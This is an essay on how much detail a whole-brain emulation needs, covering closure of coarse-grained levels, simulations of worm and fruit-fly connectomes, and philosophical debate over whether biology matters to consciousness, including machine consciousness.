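*Whole-brain emulation* is the proposed technology of scanning a particular brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Its planners have to choose how much detail to copy. A copy with too little detail won't work as the brain did, but each further layer requires a finer scan and a larger computer. The planners hope to find a level at which the present state is enough to determine what happens next, without information about the finer detail underneath.

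### Eleven levels of copying

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the original's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level. By this standard, Blockhead simulates Aunt Bertha but doesn't emulate her. The paper's list of possible levels adapts one John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

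| Level | Name | What the model has to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the mind processes it |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional regions and the links between them, alike across the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
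| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The position of each molecule |
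| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 down, each level includes everything in the level above and adds to it. The neuron-by-neuron nation of China belongs at level 4. Much of the chemistry that Cao considers essential first appears at level 6.

Simulating the brain at the upper levels takes relatively little computing power but a great deal of understanding, because a programmer has to know what a brain region does before writing something that does it. At lower levels the physics is better understood, but the computing power required rises steeply, and level 11 may be impossible to simulate. The data also change from a small amount of very complex information to an enormous list of simple facts, such as where each molecule is. Even the middle levels require a scan with a resolution of about 5 nanometres, to trace the thinnest nerve fibres, which are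 about 50 nanometres across.

In an informal poll, workshop participants made educated guesses about the level of detail emulation would need. Most expected something between levels 4 and 6, two were more hopeful about less detailed levels, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. In the MIRI interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene, one of the participants, complained that the plan dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address how to work out what an unknown component does. Koene thinks the level needed depends on that.

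In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call it "a central, unresolved question" which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They list glial cells, particular proteins and chemicals that adjust how neurons respond among the details whose importance is unknown. According to the report's web edition (2025), an emulation must at least include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses and a variety of cell types, and run on the timescale of spikes, but it may treat each neuron as a single point. This minimum is close to level 4, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't claim that it is enough. They want researchers to find out what is enough by collecting every kind of data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies.

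Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise propose to decide by testing what a copy can do. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a framework that starts from what instruments can measure in a living brain and treats this as the limit on how faithful a copy can be. That limit is useful to engineers, but it can't give functionalists a stopping point, because whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on how well instruments can measure their brain.

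### When a level is closed

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan assumes that the brain has *scale separation*, which means that processes that differ enormously in size, speed or energy can be independent of one another. In a computer, the memory's next contents depend on its present contents and the input, so one can emulate an old machine without simulating the currents in its wires. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, they can't predict the large movements without simulating the small ones.

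This idea has a precise form. Let x be a complete detailed state of a system, F(x) the state that follows it one step later, and p(x) the group to which a coarser description assigns x. The grouping p is *closed* under the dynamics F if

p(x) = p(y) implies p(F(x)) = p(F(y)).

So if the coarse description doesn't distinguish two states now, it won't distinguish their successors either. There is then a rule G that takes each group to the next one, with G(p(x)) = p(F(x)). Anyone who knows G and the present group can predict every later group without looking at the detail.

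A toy nerve cell is either firing or silent and contains one protein, which is either bent or straight. The cell has four states and cycles through them.

| State now | Next state | Grouped by firing | Grouped by protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: firing, bent | 2 | firing → silent | bent → bent |
| 2: silent, bent | 3 | silent → firing | bent → straight |
| 3: firing, straight | 4 | firing → silent | straight → straight |
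| 4: silent, straight | 1 | silent → firing | straight → bent |

The grouping by firing is closed because states 1 and 3 both lead to silence, and states 2 and 4 both lead to firing. Its rule G is that the cell alternates between firing and silence. The grouping by protein is not closed, because states 1 and 2 both have a bent protein, but the protein stays bent after state 1 and straightens after state 2. Predicting the protein's next shape also requires knowing whether the cell is firing.

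If one law changes so that a bent protein stops a silent cell from firing, state 2 leads to state 4. Both states are silent, but state 2 now leads to silence and state 4 to firing. The grouping by firing is therefore no longer closed, and a description of when the cell fires must include the protein. Whether a molecular detail belongs in a description of neurons thus depends on the dynamics, and experiments can provide evidence about it.

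For the definition to fit a brain, the condition must hold for every input the system might receive, and in a noisy system the members of a group need only have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other groups. Sandberg and Bostrom add that a brain may be chaotic, so that tiny errors grow until the copy and the original diverge. Like Chalmers, they would accept a copy whose errors stay within the brain's own noise.

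Some coarse levels probably fail the test. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. One neuron hardly changes the average activity of a region, so two brains with nearly the same averages may go on to do different things. Describing the crab's stomach circuits only by their rhythm fails in a similar way, since circuits with matching rhythms in cool water behaved differently in hot water.

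### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report an experiment by Randi and colleagues which suggests that even in this worm, wiring and electrical activity do not form a closed level. Randi's team used light to activate neurons one at a time in the worm's head, recorded the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring, because neurons also release substances that act outside the synapses. Many of these substances are *neuropeptides*, small protein-like molecules that carry signals, which no simulation of the worm yet includes.

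OpenWorm, a project launched in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but in that version signals ran from the nervous system to the body and not back. In BAAIWorm (2024), signals run both ways. It models 136 of the neurons, each divided into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel, which puts it at level 5. Its body has 96 muscles and steers towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag. But its builders adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, and checked individual cell models against direct electrical recordings for only five neurons. A model this adjustable might reproduce a zigzag even if level 5 omitted something important.

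A failed prediction can be equally hard to interpret. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Later predictions may have failed because the recorded activity isn't closed and unrecorded chemistry had begun to matter, or because the networks had too little data. Their errors shrank steadily with more recordings, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting activity for about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

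### The fruit fly

The adult fruit fly has far more neurons, but biologists have now mapped the connections of its whole brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned such a map, called a *connectome*, into a working model of 127,400 neurons.

The model treats every neuron alike, as a single voltage that drifts back to a resting value of −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage, and when it reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires and resets. The strength of each signal is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by a constant, which is the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to choose. Whether the signal raises or lowers the voltage depends on whether the sending neuron's transmitter, as predicted from microscope images, excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues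 left out the shapes of neurons, differences among receptors, neuropeptides, the fly's internal state and *gap junctions*, through which current passes directly from one cell to another. They also assumed that no neuron fires until something stimulates it.

Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps to extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. When they activated the simulated sugar sensors at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They then predicted which of 106 neuron types would activate MN9, and used light to switch on the same types in living flies.

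| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted activation | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Most types have no effect on the proboscis, though, so predicting "none" every time would have been correct for 87 per cent. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, or 84 per cent excluding this screen. One of the model's surprising successes was its prediction that Ir94e taste neurons, which researchers had linked with attraction to salt, would suppress feeding, as they did in real flies.

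Some of the model's errors seem to come from what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis, probably by silencing another inhibitory neuron. In the model that neuron is already silent, so Phantom cannot inhibit it further. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

### Giving the fly a body

A simulated brain has to control something before anyone can score its behaviour, and the connection between brain and body can produce much of that behaviour. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, which had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, described a fly-brain model that controls a simulated body in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the legs when the model seemed to have no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.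 Then, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports, another group made a network based on a *worm's* connectome control the fly's body. The researchers had trained a component between the network and the body to imitate real flies, and this component could evidently supply the skill however the network was wired.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did not train their model, which they published in October in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. It has 172,433 neurons, covers the brain and nerve cord, and keeps the values that Shiu and colleagues used. Minnick's team chose 15 pathways that biologists already understood, and wrote down in advance what would count as success. Seven passed fully, meaning that they met the criterion and the response disappeared when the researchers rewired the network.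 Four passed only with help or in part, and four failed. Two of the seven full passes need a qualification. The chosen steering neurons drove the legs on their own side, as the criterion required, but in the simulated body this turns the fly the wrong way.

Several of the shortfalls have identifiable causes. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump excites the jumping muscle's motor neuron largely through gap junctions, which the map omits. The pathway worked once Minnick and colleagues added a substitute by hand. Some steering neurons work by reducing activity in the legs' circuits, which is impossible in a network that is already silent. An odour activated 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, until the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

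Minnick and colleagues' most striking result was that their simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of mazes, but only 18 per cent when they rewired its brain. In November, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *The cyborg fly* to find out where this success came from. A rule that Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The brain supplies a single number, which measures how attractive the odour is. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged this limit. The rebuilt fly did somewhat worse than the original, but its success rate showed a similar drop when its brain was rewired.

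| Sources reached, out of 32 | Brain supplies the number | Number fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning area removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the hand-written rule switched off, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, no more than a random walk did. So the wiring affects the result only by setting one number, and the experiment doesn't show that the simulated brain can navigate.

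Muñoz Arias also ran models of two flies' complete nervous systems, one female and one male, in simulated bodies. The wiring produced feeding movements, a reflex that stiffens a leg when something pushes it, and commands for turning in flight, but not coordinated walking or stable flight.

These tests also suggest that different functions need to be described at different levels of detail. MN9 still responded to sugar when Muñoz Arias exchanged connections between neurons of the same type, but it almost stopped firing when he shuffled the numbers of synapses. So feeding depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, not on which individual cells do. The leg reflex depended on finer detail, since in most tests it changed even when he swapped only neurons of the same type.

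More detail did not always help. Models of the leg circuits at level 4, with individual spikes, almost never produced a rhythm. When Muñoz Arias represented each neuron by its average firing rate, as at level 3, and gave the circuits a smooth command, most of the male's leg circuits and half of the female's oscillated. Spikes may still matter to walking, since a crude model of spikes can be less accurate than a good model of averages. The success of a simulation is therefore only indirect evidence about its level, because a model may fail either when its level omits something or when its numbers are wrong.

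### Is a closed level a stopping point?

Closure gives functionalists an answer to the collapse argument's third premise, that any reason for adding one layer of detail is equally a reason for adding the next. Suppose they start with the firing of neurons and add whatever else affects it, which includes gap junctions and probably neuropeptides. Once the description is closed, further detail makes no difference to how its contents develop, so the reason for adding detail no longer applies. If the description closes above the level of molecules, anything that follows the same rule has the same organization, whatever its material. That could include a silicon network or a crowd with good enough instructions.

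However, a system can have several closed levels. The toy cell has three: the grouping by firing, the full list of four states, and a single group containing all four states, which is closed because the cell never leaves it. The finest grouping, which corresponds to physics, and the single group, which amounts to no description at all, are closed in every system, so closure alone gives no reason to prefer either.

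If the description must fix the system's outputs, we can no longer put every state in a single group, unless the system always does the same thing. But we can still group states by what the system would go on to do, and Blockhead satisfies that grouping. This grouping is also closed. If two states would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of inputs, so would the states that follow them after the same input, because the remaining outputs are part of a series that was already the same for both. It is the coarsest closed grouping that fixes outputs.

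To exclude Blockhead, functionalists have to start from something inside the system, such as the firing of neurons. Closure then determines how much they must add, but it doesn't justify that starting point. Someone who started from blood flow, or from the shapes of proteins, might end with a different closed description. Functionalists could choose among these descriptions using a measure that ranked levels by causal power, but they would have to defend that measure too.

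The brain may also have no cleanly closed level between behaviour and molecules. So far, the simulations fit either possibility. Modellers could add each feature that Minnick and colleagues found missing, as one would expect if a closed level lies a little further down. But features would also be missing if every level depended on the one below, as Chirimuuta's view of living tissue would suggest. In that case, a functionalist who relied on closure would have to extend the description down to molecules, as the collapse argument predicts.

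An approximately closed level is more realistic, but one then has to specify how much error is acceptable and over what period. A model without neuropeptides might predict an escape jump, which is over in a fraction of a second, but fail to predict a day of learning. If pain depends on how the brain changes over minutes, a level that is nearly closed only for milliseconds isn't enough. The brain's own noise provides a natural limit on the error, but the period depends on which mental states one wants to describe.

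Even an exactly closed level would not show that a copy has the original's experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom treat sameness of experience as a separate criterion of success and say that it assumes multiple realizability. They also say that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. That seems too strong where experience is concerned, because even someone who thinks that pain depends on proteins could predict that an accurate copy of a person's neural activity would complain of toothache, whether or not it felt any. In the original toy cell, we can ignore the protein when predicting firing because it makes no difference to when the cell fires. To show that we can also ignore it when asking what a creature feels, a functionalist needs something like Chalmers's argument about behaviour and experience. It is also disputed whether a program that calculates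 the brain's states has the brain's organization at all.

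## Chemical synapses and the frog-like computer: whether biology matters beyond its function

Even if we could predict everything a brain's neurons do without mentioning molecules, the molecules might still matter to experience. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (online 2025, print 2026), Block argues that carrying out the right computation may not be enough for consciousness, because the mechanism that carries it out may matter too.

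He argues against *computational functionalism*, the view that certain computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. This view is narrower than functionalism, which allows causal roles of any kind. By consciousness he means *phenomenal consciousness*, or what an experience is like for the one having it. He distinguishes this from *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, decisions and speech. He thinks a machine might have access consciousness without experiencing anything, and that a simple animal might have experiences but very limited cognition.

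### Adding and freezing

Block's argument starts from the distinction between roles and realizers. An electronic circuit and a set of gears can both add, and if consciousness is like addition, it doesn't matter what does the computing.

In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that consciousness might instead resemble freezing. A computer can carry out all the calculations that describe a liquid turning into a crystal without anything in it freezing. Reasoning seems different, because a machine that goes through the steps of reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block doesn't claim to know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. He says we can only extrapolate from ourselves, either from our computations or from the mechanisms beneath them, and he gives each a probability of 50 per cent.

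Those figures reflect ignorance more than evidence. Each heading covers many possible properties, and consciousness might require some from both. But the choice matters, because extrapolating from computations makes sophisticated AI a better candidate for consciousness than insects, while extrapolating from mechanisms does the opposite.

The comparison with freezing also allows for more kinds of conscious system than the paper's title suggests. Water, mercury and iron all undergo the same physical process when they freeze, without sharing a computation or a material. Block accepts the parallel and says that the mechanisms he calls *subcomputational* matter and the material does not. Our neurons signal with ions such as calcium and potassium, but he thinks that neurons using other ions might be conscious if they worked in a similar way.

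### Two kinds of synapse

Block's main candidate for such a mechanism is signalling that is partly electrical and partly chemical. At a chemical synapse, an electrical pulse becomes a chemical signal and then an electrical one again. Electrical synapses, made of gap junctions like those missing from the map of the fly's brain, skip this conversion. The chemical route seems roundabout, so Block asks what animals gain from it.

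Block finds a clue in comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, though biologists dispute this. During at least one stage of a comb jelly's life, its nervous system is entirely electrical except where it connects with sense organs and muscles. Block told Carroll that this design seems to have been an evolutionary dead end, whereas electrochemical nervous systems led to much more complex animals, including us.

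He called this speculation, and the evidence is weak. Comb jellies still exist, and a single lineage can fail to produce complex descendants for many reasons. If chemical synapses did make complex animals possible, they may have done so by improving what nervous systems could do, regardless of whether the animals felt anything.

The paper considers two such improvements, inhibition and learning. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, Block says that chemical synapses let neurons inhibit one another but admits that some electrical synapses do this too. Learning in animal brains requires chemical synapses, but computers also learn, by changing stored numbers. If chemical synapses matter because they make learning possible, a computer that learns equally well may not need them. Block has not found any other reason why they would matter,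 and he concludes that if biology is crucial, a breakthrough is needed to explain why.

In the comments on the post, one reader points out that psychedelic drugs can alter perception dramatically and are structurally similar to neurotransmitters. SelfAwarePatterns replies that the drugs also change how likely neurons are to fire. They therefore provide no evidence that the chemistry affects experience in any other way.

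### Does the mechanism have a role of its own?

SelfAwarePatterns also objects that anything that fills a role has a causal role of its own at a lower level. Inhibition between neurons illustrates this.

| Role | What can fill it |
|---|---|
| Making the next neuron less likely to fire | A chemical synapse, or some electrical ones |
| Making it less likely to fire by releasing a molecule | GABA, or another inhibitory transmitter |
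| Being a molecule that opens a certain chloride channel | Anything with the right shape and charge |

Someone who insists that inhibition has to be chemical has moved from the first row to the second, which is like adding forces to the description of the drinks machine. The new description is more detailed and its vocabulary is more physical, but it still describes causes and effects. Block's remark about ions strengthens the objection, because if other ions would serve as well, what matters is what the ions do.

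Block replies that the series ends. If we keep asking what fills each role, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless the physical world consists of information at bottom, a hypothesis known as "it from bit". This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks everything in the brain is computation. But something can have a causal role without computing anything, so functionalism in the broad sense can still be true unless physics contains something besides roles. It also doesn't follow that whatever lies at the bottom is what matters to consciousness. Computer chips, for example, also contain electrons, which are not computations.

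A better reply is that a lower-level role can matter without being part of any *psychological* role. Suppose engineers replaced every chemical synapse in someone's brain with an electrical device that passed on the same signals at the same times and changed with experience as the synapse would have. Cao doubts that anyone could build such devices, but if they worked, the person's pain would keep all its psychological causes and effects. If the person nevertheless stopped feeling anything, chemical signalling would have been necessary for pain without affecting what pain does in the person's mind.

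A functionalist could agree with Block about this case by including chemical signalling in the description of pain's role, and the two would then count the same systems as conscious. But the functionalist would need a reason to include a detail that makes no difference to what anyone believes, wants or does, and it is hard to think of one. Block's hypothesis therefore differs from fine-grained functionalism mainly in how it explains why the mechanism matters.

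### A computer with a frog's abilities

*Biological naturalism* is the view that consciousness requires something biological. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of it using an imagined computer. Suppose that frogs are conscious, and that engineers try to build a computer with a frog's "broad-brush" abilities. These include whatever an observer could readily see the frog do, and coarse cognitive mechanisms such as long-term memory or a way of finding objects' edges in an image. The computer doesn't need a counterpart for each of the frog's cells.

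In the version Schwitzgebel calls Flavor One, the engineers will fail because the abilities depend on something that familiar kinds of computer lack, such as a metabolism. In Flavor Two, they may succeed, but their machine will feel nothing because consciousness also requires some fine-grained process that the computer lacks.

To defend Flavor One, a biological naturalist has to identify an ability that consciousness requires and show that ordinary computers could not have it. Schwitzgebel thinks this will be difficult. The leading scientific theories of consciousness propose abilities such as sharing information throughout a system or monitoring one's own states, which computers could in principle have. Unusual physics is not much help either, since the ability of quantum computers to factor large numbers efficiently is one that conscious human beings lack, just as ordinary computers do.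 Cao's argument that only living tissue can do what neurons do wouldn't be enough, because the frog-like computer doesn't have to contain anything that works like a neuron.

Schwitzgebel objects that Flavor Two risks collapsing into Flavor One. We would expect consciousness to have some important role in an animal's psychology. If it does, a computer without consciousness should lack some important ability, in which case the engineers haven't matched the frog. If the computer has all the frog's important abilities, consciousness seems to have no important role. Schwitzgebel does not rule this out, but he thinks anyone who claims it needs an argument.

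Alternatively, consciousness might play an important role in a frog while something else plays the same role in the computer. One drinks machine stores credit with a toothed wheel and another with a memory circuit, and the wheel still has a function even though a circuit could replace it. Similarly, consciousness might be how frogs learn flexibly, even if there are other ways to do so. A role functionalist will say that whatever plays this role *is* consciousness, but that is the point in dispute. So Flavor Two need not collapse, although its defenders still have to explain why whatever plays this role in the computer would do so without any experience.

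Block treats abilities as at least some evidence of experience. He told Carroll he would be much more impressed by an AI that expressed a first-person point of view if its training data had contained nothing written from that point of view. He said such an AI would give some indication that a very different realizer can produce experience.

### Alien frogs

Schwitzgebel's second argument against Flavor Two is a fuller version of his argument about aliens. Pober and Schwitzgebel present it in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* as a response to Cao, Block and other critics. The argument runs roughly as follows.

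1. The universe probably contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways, and they probably evolved in a variety of materials.
2. If only humans and a few other species were conscious, we would have an exceptional position in the universe.
3. Without evidence, we should not assume that our position is exceptional. Copernicus and later astronomers found that the Earth is not the centre of the solar system and that the solar system is not the centre of the galaxy.
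4. So sophisticated aliens are probably conscious, and consciousness doesn't require exactly our biology.

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) say that the critics have considered only whether *humanlike* consciousness requires human biology. A being with very different experiences might not need human biology to be conscious. They also apply the argument to other animals, since Earth would be a strangely lucky place if its frogs were conscious and equally complex alien animals were not.

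The argument works against anyone who thinks consciousness requires particular molecules, but less well against Block, who allows for other ions. If evolution usually needs chemical signalling to produce complex behaviour, most sophisticated aliens will have it, and we are not especially lucky to have it too. UC Riverside's *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says* (2026) cites octopuses, insects and vertebrates as evidence that evolution has produced more than one design, but all of these animals have neurons with chemical synapses.

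Going from aliens to computers is also a further step. Schwitzgebel argues that once we accept some differences in material, anyone who excludes silicon chips has to explain why that difference matters. But Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, don't extend the assumption to machines designed to mimic superficial signs of consciousness. The frog-like computer matches the frog's coarse inner mechanisms as well as the superficial signs. But because its designers modelled it on the frog, its froglike behaviour is weaker evidence of consciousness than an alien's would be.

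### Rhythms across the brain

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, understands biological naturalism in a way that many functionalists could accept. He takes it to imply that a system's physical make-up affects what it does in ways that matter to having a mind, but not that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and differ in whether they are conscious. However people program a computer, the activities inside it differ from those inside a brain.

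His main example is the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. They consist of ions moving back and forth across cell membranes, and instruments outside the skull can detect them. The rhythms affect when neurons fire, and the firing affects the rhythms. In people, flies, bees and octopuses, they differ between sleep, waking and anaesthesia, and change with attention.

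Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are by-products. Even pendulum clocks can synchronize. But when researchers used a device on the scalp to make one slow rhythm more synchronized, people did better at memory tasks. Grabowska and colleagues used a reward circuit in flies' brains to switch the flies' attention to an object that would normally interest them less, and a brain rhythm changed as well. Godfrey-Smith considers the fly experiment less convincing than the human one because the researchers did not manipulate the rhythm itself. The human experiment suggests that rhythms help people remember, but it does not show that people need them to feel anything.

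A computer could calculate how the rhythms change, but the machine itself would not have them. Godfrey-Smith thinks some future hardware might have them if its nodes had something like cell membranes and the sizes and shapes of its parts affected the rhythms. The hardware would not have to be fully alive. Godfrey-Smith (2023) had similarly argued that an artificial system would need different hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly.

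Schwitzgebel reads Godfrey-Smith as a Flavor One theorist, but the 2026 essay is at least as close to Flavor Two. It suggests that a nervous system may make only a fine-grained difference to cognition but a large difference to experience. A computer could then match a frog's broad abilities and feel nothing because it lacked a brain's rhythms. Those rhythms are still something a brain *does*, so this is fine-grained functionalism described in physical terms. Flavor Two therefore includes both theorists who require a fine-grained function and theorists who require something besides function.

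### What being alive might add

Godfrey-Smith picks out one activity of living brains, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on being alive. Seth begins with perception, which he thinks consists of the brain's best guesses about what causes its sensory signals. The brain predicts these signals and then reduces the errors in its predictions. Many of the predictions are about the body and serve to keep it in a state in which it can survive. Seth connects emotions and moods with these bodily predictions.

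Survival also depends on what happens in each cell. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary, a process called *autopoiesis*. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but not itself. Seth argues that reducing prediction errors and running a metabolism may be one physical process, the minimization of a quantity called *free energy*, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute this. If he is right, there is no clear boundary between what a brain does and what keeps it alive. He cites evidence that neurons fire some spikes partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals.

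Seth describes a weak and a strong way in which consciousness might depend on its material. In the weak version, consciousness depends on functions that only some materials can perform, such as those involving continuous electrical fields or very precise timing. In the strong version, the material is part of the definition of the functions, as it is for metabolism. The weak version is another fine-grained functionalism. The strong version is closer to the identity theory, but Seth does not limit life to carbon, so even this version does not limit consciousness to brains. He writes that implementing the brain's mechanisms "at the right level of granularity" would by definition produce consciousness. But he doesn't say which level is right, so he faces the same question as functionalists.

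Bradford Saad discusses the published replies to Seth in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* (Meditations on Digital Minds). Leonard Dung reduces Seth's case to two premises, that only living systems have a certain feature and that consciousness requires it. Dung argues that Seth gives no reason to accept the second premise for any of the features he mentions. Matthias Michel adds that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimize free energy, and that people go on breathing under general anaesthesia. Seth could correctly answer that he never said all living things are conscious, and that a necessary condition can be present without consciousness, but this gives no reason to accept the second premise. Schwitzgebel disputes the first premise, arguing that a robot could maintain and rebuild itself and that desktop computers arguably do so already.

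Seth also repeats Block's charge that the replacement argument begs the question. Saad answers that the argument gives reasons for finding the alternatives implausible, so it does not simply assume its conclusion. He reports that Block has since changed his mind about the charge.

Saad's position is harder to classify, because he takes biological naturalism seriously but finds little support for it. *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* formulates a "biological requirement", on which having experiences requires having biological states. Saad presents the possibility of conscious AI as depending on whether this requirement holds, but he does not defend the requirement. In his reply to Seth, he points out that many functions, such as holding a door open, which a computer can do, are neither computations nor tied to one material. He adds that some identity theories allow for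 conscious AI, since a theory can identify experiences with physical types that occur outside brains.

| | What biology may contribute | Could something artificial have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Electrochemical signalling | Perhaps, if it used similar mechanisms |
| Godfrey-Smith | Large-scale electrical rhythms, among other things | Perhaps, with new kinds of hardware |
| Seth | Metabolism and self-production | Perhaps, if it were in some sense alive |
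| Saad | Nothing that anyone has yet shown to be necessary | He leaves this open |

None of these positions implies that only brains can be conscious. If Block or Godfrey-Smith is right, functionalists who describe the mind only in terms of computation describe it in too little detail. They could add the relevant mechanism to their description and still attribute experiences to an artificial system that had it.

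### Beyond every description

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner argues that this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. Engineers are already building machines that use prediction errors, continuous processes or precise timing. If biological naturalists say that consciousness depends on such features, they may soon have to attribute consciousness to machines. If they exclude each feature once machines have it, they are only appealing to whatever engineers have not yet built.

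Kleiner's solution is to take Putnam's definition of functionalism and allow any mathematical description in place of the machine table. In this broad sense, functionalism is true if creatures that can feel pain have a formal description of a certain kind, and that description also determines which inputs cause them pain. Biological naturalism can then be defined as the claim that no such description exists.

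This would make biology matter beyond its function, however finely that function is specified. But it would exclude most of the biological naturalists discussed so far. Godfrey-Smith's rhythms and Block's electrochemical signals are physical processes that scientists can describe mathematically, so anyone who based consciousness on them would be a functionalist by Kleiner's definition. A biological naturalist in Kleiner's sense has to say that conscious creatures share no formal organization that makes them conscious, which leaves it unclear how anyone could find out what biology contributes.

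## The molecular and quantum duplicate: what happens at the finest level of detail

According to the collapse argument, functionalists who keep adding detail will end up with a description that only brains and near-duplicates of brains fit. Whether this is right depends on the terms they use as well as how much detail they include. A slightly altered brain is a good first test case.

### A brain made with heavy hydrogen

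Deuterium is a form of hydrogen with a neutron in its nucleus as well as a proton, so it weighs about twice as much. It forms the same bonds as ordinary hydrogen. If someone's brain were copied exactly, except with deuterium in place of every hydrogen atom, a chemist would draw the same molecular structures for both brains.

The copy's reactions would run at different speeds, however. Atoms in a bond vibrate even in their lowest energy state, and deuterium has less of this vibrational energy because it is heavier. Breaking a bond between carbon and deuterium therefore takes about 4.8 kilojoules per mole more than breaking one between carbon and ordinary hydrogen. Thermal energy at body temperature is about 2.6 in the same units. If the speed of a reaction depends on breaking that bond, then roughly

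speed with hydrogen ÷ speed with deuterium ≈ e^(4.8 / 2.6) ≈ 6.3

Reactions that break a bond to hydrogen usually run two to seven times slower with deuterium, while other reactions slow down much less. The reactions in a deuterium copy of a brain would therefore fall out of step with one another instead of all slowing equally. The copy would probably soon die, as mammals do when deuterium replaces between a third and a half of the hydrogen in their body water.

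The copy has the same organization as the original if the description covers only chemical structure, but not if it covers reaction rates. The collapse argument's first premise, that functionalists have to choose a level of detail, is therefore true. Its second premise, that some plainly mindless systems fit coarse descriptions, is true of the coarsest descriptions, since an economy could be rigged to fit them. The premise is doubtful for a neuron-by-neuron description, because a crowd that fit one would not be plainly mindless.

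According to the third premise, any reason for adding one layer of detail is equally a reason for adding the next. Deuterium is a counterexample. A functionalist might include reaction rates because they affect what neurons do. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, so everyone's brain contains some. If one of these atoms swaps places with an ordinary hydrogen atom in a nearby water molecule, the exact arrangement of atoms in the brain changes, but probably no neuron does anything different. The reason for including reaction rates is therefore not a reason to include the swap. The third premise is false as it stands, though a functionalist still has to justify a particular stopping point.

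### A computer that tracks every molecule

The fourth premise is that at the finest level of detail, only brains and near-duplicates of brains fill the role. Suppose engineers built a machine with a small processor for each molecule in a person's brain. Each processor records its molecule's position and motion, and uses its neighbours' records to calculate what the molecule does next.

A brain contains roughly 4 × 10^25 molecules, most of them water. Suppose a machine simulated each molecule with its own processor. If each processor took a trillion atoms, the machine would weigh about two billion tonnes, as much as a rock a kilometre across. If it needed a microsecond to work out each femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) of the brain's activity, simulating one second would take about thirty years. Nobody is likely to build such a machine, but no known law of nature obviously forbids it. Cao suspects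 that the amount of computation needed to simulate molecules could make some simulations physically impossible. On these figures, the main obstacle is time, which matters only if speed is part of the functional role.

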